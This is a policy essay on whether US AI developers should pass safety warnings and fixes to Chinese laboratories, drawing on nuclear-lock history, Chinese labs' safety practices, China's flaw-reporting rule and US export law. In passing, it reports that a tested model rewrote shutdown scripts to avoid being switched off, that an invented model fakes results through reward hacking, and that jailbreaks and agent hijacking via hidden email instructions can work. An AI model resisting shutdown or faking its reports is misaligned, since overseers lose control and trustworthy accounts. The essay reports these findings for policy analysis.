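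The locks became much more complex. Advanced American versions have twelve-digit codes, disable the weapon after repeated wrong guesses and sit deep inside it. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing one should be extremely hard. Nobody could fit such a lock to a foreign warhead from a general description. The installer would have to know the warhead's design, and the warhead's owner might learn a good deal about American warheads.

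China asked for help at least twice. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site in 1982 and took the earlier request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal objection looks weak, because the treaty's ban on helping others make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and the treaty counts China as an established one. The Clinton administration refused another request in the 1990s because it feared revealing American weapon designs. The basic idea had been public since 1962, so China was presumably asking for the engineering that McNaughton had left out.

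American officials decided that the law barred them from transferring the locks to Pakistan, and Pakistani officials feared that the devices would contain a hidden switch that let Washington disable their weapons. From 2001 the United States instead spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. Pakistan seems to have developed its own locks. American and Russian weapons scientists, by contrast, had been visiting each other's laboratories since 1992, and they worked together as peers, according to Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time.

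### Political cost and proliferation risk

One of two explanations that compete with Ding's is that leaders may avoid helping a rival because their opponents at home will punish them for it. If so, the United States should have kept quiet in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and shared more with China in the 1990s, when American companies were rushing to invest there. It did the opposite. But a speech about American precautions hardly looked like aid to Moscow, so the political risk may have been low even in 1962.

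The other explanation is proliferation risk. Sharing a safeguard can reveal information about weapon design, and offering one to a new nuclear power may suggest that the rest of the world accepts its arsenal. This fits the refusal to share safeguards with Pakistan, which first tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It also fits the Clinton administration's stated reason for refusing China, whose links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea worried officials.

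The more closely engineers build a lock into a warhead, the more they must reveal about the warhead to explain the lock, so proliferation risk is hard to separate from complexity. Four cases are too few to be sure whether a lack of trust or a fear of leaks mattered more. Hecker's account of the Chinese case suggests that a lack of trust, at least between scientists, was not the main obstacle.

### The laboratory exchanges with China

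By 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting for more than a decade. Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China built its warheads to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. After visiting the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, Hecker recommended cooperation on basic science, the conversion of defence work to civilian uses, nonproliferation and weapon safety, the last of which particularly interested his hosts.

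*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) dates the formal programme to a State Department request in July 1994. The department limited the initial work to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies oversaw the contacts. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material. By then Los Alamos had lost much of its close contact with the Chinese weapons scientists. People willing to discuss weapon safety had known each other for years, but their governments kept the subject off the agenda.

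The programme ended within a year of the Beijing demonstration. A US House committee led by Christopher Cox had been investigating missile technology transfers to China, and in October 1998 it extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In its May 1999 report, the committee alleged that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and that Chinese visitors had used the exchanges to collect intelligence. US agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and China broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

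### What the Cox Report established

Some of the alleged espionage did happen. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarines. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. It could not tell how much of China's progress came from spying, contact with foreign scientists, published material or its own research.

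Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, found little support for the committee's broader claims. Apart from the informant's data on one warhead, they saw no evidence for the other alleged thefts, and they thought it extremely unlikely that China could build a new generation of warheads from stolen information without testing them. They were not entirely disinterested, since one of them handled Chinese affairs at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which took part in the exchanges, and their editor was a former director of the laboratory.

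A Livermore paper, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, disputes the suggestion that the contacts were uncontrolled and describes elaborate controls in place from the beginning. Controls can fail, so information may still have leaked, but nobody has shown publicly that China learned about the W-88 through the exchanges.

Hecker defends the exchanges, but he provides better evidence for their critics than the Cox Report did. He believes China was less interested in particular weapon secrets than in how Americans organised research, including how universities fed the laboratories and how scientists used experiments to check their computer codes. Such methods can remain useful long after information about a particular weapon is out of date. The China Academy of Engineering Physics has since rebuilt itself largely on the American model, with its own graduate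 school and advanced experimental facilities, and China's arsenal has grown to perhaps 600 warheads. Most of this learning probably came from published work, study abroad and Chinese scientists returning from American institutions, so refusing the exchanges would not have prevented it.

The two sides also wanted different things from each other. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the academy, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related matters. The academy wanted joint work in basic science, partly because this would improve its science more cheaply. During Hecker's visit in October 1994, his hosts conducted a nuclear test without his knowledge, which helped to prepare a more advanced generation of warheads. The same test series, which ended in 1996, also produced a safer explosive for those warheads.

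### What ended with the exchanges

The United States lost information too. Agnew had brought home rock samples from the Chinese test site, which Los Alamos wanted because the type of rock affects the seismic signal from an explosion. Hecker's group had seen weapons facilities that American officials could not otherwise visit. Most of that access ended when the exchanges stopped.

China's weapons laboratories had also begun working with Russia's in the early 1990s, and Hecker finds signs that the relationship was continuing in 2020. That cooperation focused more on science relevant to nuclear weapons than on the security measures the Americans had promoted. He also thought Russia might have helped China with coded locks by 1994. An American refusal may therefore have removed American influence without depriving China of help.

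Attempts to restart the exchanges failed because China wanted a letter from the Energy Department stating that past cooperation had been "legal" and "mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the department's nuclear security agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". The administration evidently worried about the political consequences of endorsing cooperation after the Cox Report had made it look like a mistake. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for exchanges to resume with less sensitive work.

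Cooperation with China's civilian institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve physical security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Official cooperation has since broken down again, according to the non-profit NTI (2026). In July 2026, NTI held an unofficial dialogue between Chinese and American experts at the centre.

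### How far the comparison with AI holds

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the history of the locks to argue that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit. It warns that doing so should not advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects for engagement than technical work.

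The comparison is weakest where a safeguard changes what a model can do, because a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. The training change in the invented example would make a model's reports more honest and also make the model more useful on long projects, so an army that received it would gain more than the Soviet Union gained from McNaughton's speech. A control that keeps a thief or a disloyal employee from copying a model's weights would be a closer equivalent of the lock, because it too would leave the owner free to use the model as it wished.

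Even the locks may have encouraged some risk compensation. Once American leaders could rely on the locks, they could spread nuclear weapons more widely in Europe. This made the weapons harder for the Soviet Union to destroy or capture all at once, so it was not simply reckless. But it shows that a safeguard can change how a government deploys a weapon even if it has no effect on the weapon's power.

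The Soviet Union also already had its nuclear weapons. A laboratory that is behind in AI may not yet have built the system that a safeguard is meant to control, and the safeguard might help it build that system. This matters less for the two open-weight developers in the invented example, whose faulty models are already in use. Withholding help would not remove those models, just as it would not have removed the Soviet arsenal.

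Governments made all these decisions. McNaughton spoke for a department that could use secret intelligence to judge Soviet intentions, and an AI company has nothing comparable. But companies may find it easier to make contact. Before the 1994 visit, the physicist Yang Fujia advised Hecker that he could deal directly with the weapons academy if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military commission above it if he came as an official, with "no mixing" of the two. A company's researchers could similarly write to their Chinese counterparts without waiting for diplomats, where the law allows it, but politicians could still end the relationship as abruptly as they did in 1999.

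### What a speech can carry and what engineers must show

Many AI safeguards have a simple idea at their centre and a great deal of engineering around it:

| Safeguard | What a speech could explain | What the working version needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Fix for faked results** | Compare the model's report with a record of its commands, and reward it for admitting failure | The grader's code, the size of each reward and the mixture of tasks |
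| **Filtering training data** | Remove dangerous material before training begins | Lists of terms, a model to judge documents, and experience of how much to remove |
| **Worst-case testing** | Train away the model's refusals, then measure what it can do | Specialist questions, attack methods and people who can interpret the results |
| **Protecting weights from theft** | Require two people to approve any copy | Secure hardware, monitoring and knowledge of the company's own weak points |

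A hazard warning belongs entirely with the things a speech could explain. So do most incident reports, and a general account of a test.

The need for hands-on knowledge is probably a smaller barrier in AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Much of an AI engineer's skill ends up in code, data and settings, which a company can send as files and a competent laboratory can run without a visit. The laboratory can also try an idea hundreds of times on small models, whereas a weapons laboratory could not easily test a new lock inside a live warhead. If a complex safeguard can be sent as a file, Ding's argument implies that the sender needs less trust to transfer it but also loses the control that comes from choosing whom to work with and for how long.

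Sharing files does not transfer all the knowledge a safeguard depends on. OpenAI's attempt to filter biology out of gpt-oss had little effect even though the idea was well known, perhaps because OpenAI misjudged what to remove. A recipient that makes a similar mistake could believe its model is safe when it is not. Sharing safeguards like this might require engineers from both sides to work together, which would take far more trust in the recipient than sending a warning does.

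In the invented example, the developer could describe the fault publicly, as McNaughton described the locks, so that all four laboratories could read about it. It could offer its engineers' time to the startup and the European laboratory. If the Chinese laboratory asked for a joint project on the fix, its researchers might well be more curious about how the developer plans experiments and trains its staff than about the fault. The developer would have to decide in advance what to let them see and assume they would remember all of it.

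## Would Chinese laboratories act on a warning, and would it reach the Chinese state?

The Chinese laboratory in the invented example may never ask for a joint project. It might ignore the warning, try to fix the fault and fail, or pass the warning to a government ministry. Which of these happens depends on its willingness to act, its ability to fix the fault and its independence from the state, and a laboratory can be strong in one and weak in another.

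There is no well-documented case of an American developer privately warning a Chinese one about a fault in training, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from what Chinese laboratories promise and publish, how their models perform in outside tests, and what the law requires them to report.

### Promises and published results

Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The US has since placed it under export controls. The signatories promised to publish frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also promised to work towards sharing information. Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing its framework. It released an open-weight framework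 with Concordia AI in 2026.

More Chinese companies have made promises at home. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei and others signed a safety pledge in December 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 17 companies with voluntary commitments, according to China Daily. China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, calls the pledge an example of "imagined convergence" with Western concerns. Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company that promises it may be thinking of leaked data or banned political content rather than a model that escapes human control.

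Published test results are easier to check than promises. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted models instead of companies and found a much lower rate. Of the 857 models it reviewed, which nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

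The two figures are compatible. A company that publishes results for one flagship model and none for its thirty other releases counts as a success in the first survey and mostly as a failure in the second. The second survey also includes the period before ChatGPT's release. Neither survey covers tests that companies ran privately.

American companies publish more, though their documents have gaps too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks, but notes that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

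Some Chinese laboratories have recently made sacrifices for safety, which is better evidence of willingness than a pledge. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is one example. In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which meant giving up skills that some customers would have paid for. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

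The same month, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. Reward hacking means earning the reward in training without doing the intended task, as with the faked results in the invented example. A laboratory like DeepSeek would therefore probably recognise the fault from a short description.

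### Tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek itself paid for one of the broadest recent tests. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed the tests and ran them through the model's public interface. It agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. It tested the model with and without guardrails (extra filters around the model) and compared it with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

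The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. Its safeguards were weaker than its modest abilities might suggest:

- When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.
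- Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, most of all in biology.
- Without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With them, the figure was 12%.

The shutdown figures need some caution because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The larger problem is that people can run downloaded copies without guardrails.

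The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when staff added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software step by step. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards or hacking ability.

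Moonshot's models show a similar weakness. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 rejected requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its successor, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

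Kimi K3.1 Pro is a test of Moonshot's filtering. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks, making it the first open-weight model at that level. Moonshot arguably kept its promise, since stronger closed models already existed. But attackers can now download a model that hacks as well as a leading closed model did a few months earlier.

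Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which may be enough to support hacking even without specialised data. Nobody outside the company knows how the model would have performed with that data included. OpenAI also got disappointing results when it removed some of the biology from gpt-oss's training data. Both companies seem to have been willing to limit dangerous capabilities but less able to do so. A developer that had learned why its own filter failed could have helped either of them with a few pages of explanation.

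### What may colour the results

CAISI is not neutral. Its mission statement includes representing US interests abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's 2025 announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek study, listed censorship alongside security flaws as a possible risk to national security. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured how often the model agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points (CAISI, 2025). *Red Lines*, a US think tank's report on seven Chinese developers, similarly combines hacking ability with ideological alignment. Political bias in a model is a fair subject for study, but it is not evidence of whether the developer would fix a dangerous fault.

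In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their makers' filters, but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai might add for its own customers. This is a reasonable way to find out what a malicious user could do with a downloaded model, but it reveals less about how careful Z.ai is as a company. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results.

CAISI did report findings in Z.ai's favor. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public techniques that CAISI tried for hijacking an agent with instructions hidden in material such as emails. Concordia AI may be biased the other way, since DeepSeek was its client and Z.ai its co-author. Yet the American and Chinese evaluators broadly agree that Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones and that their safeguards are too weak for models that anyone can download. That agreement is more convincing than either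 evaluator's results alone.

A laboratory with weak safeguards may not care about safety, which would make a warning less likely to work, or it may lack knowledge, which is a reason to send one. DeepSeek's latest version did substantially better on safety than its predecessor, so at least one laboratory is improving.

### Can they fix what they hear about?

Chinese laboratories have engineers who could fix a faulty training step. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. A team that can build such a model can also run a few sample tasks to check whether the model fakes results.

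Specialised testing is harder for Chinese laboratories. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes technical research on frontier safety as a relatively new field in China. The field is growing quickly, but its research groups are concentrated at universities. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). The companies also have fewer advanced chips, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes safety evaluation among the uses affected by the shortage. A laboratory short of chips might run ten sample tasks from the US developer but not a thousand.

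State bodies provide some of the missing pressure and expertise. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, runs safety assessments that Chinese companies can register to join, according to ChinAI. In an earlier round, CAICT found that most coding models had inadequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. It considered loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China).

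Official attention to that danger has since increased. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's main cybersecurity standards committee, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads. Preventing loss of control is one of its five principles, though it calls promoting innovation the top priority. The framework is guidance, not binding law, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to a legal scholar interviewed on state television by *News 1+1* (Chen, 2026).

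The authorities can also spread a warning quickly. In 2026, WeChat users forwarded a warning about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, more than 100,000 times. According to AI Safety in China, the country's national computer emergency team then issued separate guidance for users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide to running the program safely. TC260 has also proposed eight standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

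The OpenClaw episode suggests that the US developer should describe its finding in practical terms, although OpenClaw's risks were mostly practical, such as leaked data, and the warning did not come from a foreign competitor. A product manager who reads "Your model reports experiments it never ran" has a reason to act at once, while a message about deceptive alignment might go to a research team with little influence over the next release.

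### China's two-day reporting rule

A warning to a Chinese company may reach the Chinese state. In July 2021 three government bodies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. The regulations require a company that provides hardware or software in China to report a security flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report must include the product's name and version, the technical features of the flaw, and the harm it could cause.

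A message from abroad counts as learning of a flaw, so the time limit for reporting it begins when the message arrives. The ministry shares the reports with the national computer emergency team and with a centre under the police ministry. Researchers for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2023 that some of the information also reaches the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If so, Chinese spies could learn of a flaw before its owner has patched it.

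In December 2021 the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that programs all over the world use to record their activity. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw in November, and Alibaba had told the American foundation that maintains the tool. Other Chinese companies have since had an obvious reason to report flaws to the ministry quickly.

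It is less clear that the regulations would cover an AI safety finding. They concern security flaws in network products, a category that would include an agent or the software that runs a model. A way to hijack an agent through its email would probably count. A model's tendency to fake results probably would not, because it makes the product unreliable without giving an intruder access.

A sender should not rely on that distinction. Regulators could read the rules broadly, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. A laboratory might also pass a warning to the government voluntarily. Z.ai has worked with CAICT on safety tests, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that CAICT answers to the same ministry that collects the flaw reports. An American developer should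 therefore assume that Chinese officials will read whatever it sends to a Chinese laboratory.

How much this matters depends on the finding. The ratings below are judgements about how the rules read and what a government could do:

| Finding | Does the two-day rule probably apply? | Harmful use by the state | Protective use by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning that models fake results** | No | Make its own military models more dependable | Alert other Chinese developers and their users |
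| **Way to hijack agents through email** | Yes | Spy on people whose agents still have the flaw | Order companies to repair their agents |
| **Jailbreak that works on many models** | Uncertain | Get dangerous help from foreign models | Strengthen the safeguards of Chinese models |
| **Working version of a training fix** | No | Pass it to a military laboratory | Require every developer to adopt it |

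The state's involvement is mostly an advantage for the warning about faked results, because the ministry can reach laboratories that the US developer has never heard of, and the military could read the public notice anyway. But sharing a jailbreak or a hijacking method would give the state a weapon it could use until developers everywhere had fixed the vulnerability.

### Microsoft's restriction

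Microsoft dealt with this problem in 2025. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies details of software flaws shortly before Microsoft releases patches, so that they can prepare defences for their customers. In July hackers broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. Microsoft linked some of the attackers to China and investigated whether a member of the program had leaked details of the flaws. Nobody has shown publicly that a member did.

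In August Microsoft told Bloomberg News that members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to their governments would no longer get code demonstrating an attack. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch.

The Chinese companies stayed in the program and could still protect their customers, but their government lost its head start. Microsoft also based the restriction on a legal obligation, so the restriction would apply equally to a company in a friendly country with similar laws. Intel had no such policy when it told Lenovo and Alibaba about Meltdown and Spectre before the US government.

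An AI developer could do the same with a hijacking method. It would send American and European companies the full attack while they built a defence. Once the defence was ready, the developer would send it to the Chinese laboratory with a description of the weakness. The Chinese laboratory's users would be exposed for longer, which is a real loss if clinics in Ohio run the model. If the defence took months, the developer might have to send an early warning that named only the feature to switch off. Delaying a warning about the training fault, by contrast, would not protect anyone.

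### What American developers tell their own government

Chinese laboratories have similar reasons to be cautious about American companies, which pass information to officials through California's incident reports and the White House framework. CAISI measured the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer filters switched off, which the public cannot do. If Moonshot told an American company about a jailbreak that worked on both companies' models, US officials might hear about it too.

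An American company can refuse to join a voluntary arrangement, challenge an order in court and complain in public, and several have done at least one of these. A Chinese company has much less room to refuse. But this difference matters less when a company chooses to cooperate, because a flaw it reports to its government voluntarily is just as useful to an intelligence agency as one it was forced to report. A rule would therefore be wrong to treat every Chinese laboratory as an arm of the state and every American one as independent.

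An intermediary can help a developer contact a Chinese laboratory. Concordia AI has tested DeepSeek's model and written a framework with Z.ai, and its staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). It could probably find the right person at a Chinese laboratory within a day. China also has a network, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates to February 2025, that describes itself as the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere. Both organizations are subject to Chinese law, so neither can promise to keep a finding from the authorities.

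### Safety research from China

Information about safety also travels from China to the United States. In 2023 a team at Peking University published BeaverTails, a collection of more than 330,000 questions and answers with the harmful answers labelled. The next year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used it to test WildGuard, their filter for harmful content. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a roughly 100-page study. In his newsletter, Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark judged its results similar to those of Western laboratories. Such independent confirmation is useful because a company's own tests may miss the same problems the company overlooked.

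Chinese developers also contribute open weights, such as those of DeepSeek's R1. Sheehan argues that Chinese researchers have been inventive with limited computing power and that future breakthroughs in testing and safety could come from China, though the second claim is a prediction. At April 2026's rate, Chinese researchers would publish nearly 700 papers on frontier safety in a year. That count doesn't measure the papers' quality, but American developers could probably learn something from them.

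A US ban on sending safety findings to China would not stop Americans from reading those papers. They would mostly lose unpublished information, such as a failed experiment, an early sign of a hazard or the reason a safeguard stopped working, because people tend to share such things with colleagues who reply. China's own rules could also limit what Americans receive. The 2021 regulations forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the provider of the affected product, so a Chinese laboratory could warn OpenAI about a flaw in OpenAI's software but could not give those details to the Frontier Model Forum. In October 2026 China also proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

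The Chinese laboratory in the invented example may already know something about faked results that the US developer does not. It trains its models with fewer chips, perhaps on shorter tasks, and may have noticed faked results on tasks of a different length or found a way to detect them with less compute. The US developer could ask about this in its warning. A useful answer would help the US developer fix its own models and show that the laboratory had taken the warning seriously enough to check.

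## What do the law and government channels allow a developer to send abroad?

A US developer has to check whether a message to a Chinese laboratory counts as an export before sending it. US export law covers information as well as goods, so an email or a phone call can break the law. Anyone who wilfully breaks it risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. But the rules still allow many hazard warnings, especially published ones.

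### What counts as technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. *Part 734* defines their scope, which includes almost everything in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere in the world. Whether an item subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS puts sensitive items on the Commerce Control List. Everything else subject to the regulations is classed as EAR99 and can usually go to China without a licence unless the recipient or use is restricted.

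The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, maintain or repair an item. Most other information falls outside the regulations, as do system descriptions that contain nothing proprietary.

The working fix in the invented example is almost certainly technology, because it tells the recipient how to develop a different model. The sample tasks might be technology too, since the regulations count testing prototypes as part of development. The warning is harder to classify. A developer can build a model without knowing that models fake results on long tasks, but a cautious lawyer might worry if the warning described the faulty training step in enough detail to improve a competitor's model. The developer can ask BIS for advice but may not rely on a BIS classification or advisory opinion as a ruling on whether an item is subject to the regulations.

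### Why publication is different

Published information is generally outside the regulations. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference that anyone interested can attend is enough. Findings that Frontier Model Forum members exchange would not qualify, because the recipients may use them only for listed purposes.

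Some material is exempt before publication. A developer can send an unpublished paper to a journal's foreign reviewers or to the organisers of an open conference, as long as it intends the findings to become public if accepted. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) similarly exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Certain work on technical standards is also exempt, so an American company might be able to contribute a test to a standard that Chinese engineers are helping to write.

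The government still regulates some published material that it considers dangerous. Computer files that a machine can use to make a firearm remain subject to the regulations even when they are on the internet. Some published encryption software is also regulated, though a printed book of encryption code is exempt while the same code on a disk is not. The August 2026 text has no similar rule for published AI safety findings, but BIS could try to add one.

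### Telling a foreign employee

If a company shows or explains technology to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

If a Chinese citizen on a work visa attends a meeting in San Francisco about the training fix, the law treats the developer as having exported the fix to China. This makes little difference while the fix is EAR99, because the developer could send it to most recipients in China without a licence. But if BIS moved safeguard methods onto the Commerce Control List to keep them from rivals, the developer might need licences for some of its own safety researchers, which could slow the work of finding fixes.

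### Zhipu and the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. BIS added Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, saying that its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. The company said the decision had no factual basis. An exporter needs a licence to send Zhipu anything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 items, and officials start from a presumption of refusal.

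The developer cannot avoid the licence requirement by sending the fix through Concordia AI, because the requirement also applies when a listed company is the end user. The list restricts what Americans send to Zhipu, but they may still talk to its staff, read their papers and run their published models, as Hugging Face did when it was under attack. They may also receive a warning from Zhipu.

The rules can therefore differ for two laboratories with the same fault. If only one is on the list, the developer could probably send the fix privately to the other without a licence, even if clinics in Ohio use both laboratories' models.

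BIS dealt with a similar problem when it added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to the list in May 2019. Many networks and phones already depended on Huawei, including those of some small American carriers. Four days later, BIS issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing equipment running and tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its products. BIS renewed the licence several times before ending it in August 2020, but kept a narrower, permanent permission for security research and vulnerability disclosure.

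The Huawei licence is the best precedent for letting American developers warn a listed laboratory. It protected people who relied on Huawei's equipment without restoring normal trade with the company. It also suggests that officials thought some vulnerability reports would otherwise need a licence, so a developer has reason not to assume that every warning is exempt.

The permission applied only to Huawei, and Zhipu's listing came with nothing similar. Even if BIS extended the same wording to Zhipu, a model's tendency to fake results might not count as a security vulnerability. A version written for AI would need to cover any serious fault in a listed laboratory's models. It could allow warnings and tests while still requiring a licence for working training methods.

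### Informational materials and sanctions

Sanctions are a separate set of rules, administered by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and matter more for laboratories in Iran or Russia. Under the Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress widened in 1994, the president cannot use the main sanctions statute to stop Americans from sending information or informational materials to any country. This exemption doesn't cover information under certain export controls. OFAC also interprets it to cover only works that already exist, which excludes advice written to order for a sanctioned customer.

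The boundary caused trouble in 2003, when OFAC told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that publishes research journals, that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. OFAC changed its position in April 2004, and by the end of that year it had issued a general licence for ordinary publishing activities.

A developer could therefore send an Iranian laboratory a copy of a notice it had already published. If the laboratory then asked why its model still failed the test, a detailed answer could be a technical service that needed OFAC's permission. Sanctions on Russia are less comprehensive than those on Iran, but they cover many companies and some computing services. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements, although anyone in Russia can still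 read and copy the code.

### Publish first, then write

Under these rules, the developer may publish its working fix for everyone to read, including Zhipu and the Chinese military, but it would need a licence to send the same file to one engineer at Zhipu without publishing it.

The law distinguishes private transfers from publication because a private transfer gives the recipient something that its competitors lack, and publication involves freedom of speech. The distinction makes sense for trade secrets but works badly for hazard warnings, which the sender wants the recipient to have to protect other people.

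The developer can deal with most of the problem by publishing the warning before emailing Zhipu the same text, even an hour later, because the email then contains only published information. The email should add nothing to the public notice, and the developer should have a lawyer check its answers to technical questions.

For the invented example, the rules probably work out as follows, though a lawyer would need to know more about each recipient:

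| Recipient | Published notice | Private warning or sample tasks | Private copy of the working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US hospital startup** | No licence | No licence | No licence, but showing it to foreign staff may be an export |
| **European open-weight developer** | No licence | Usually no licence | Usually no licence, but it could not pass the unpublished fix to a listed company |
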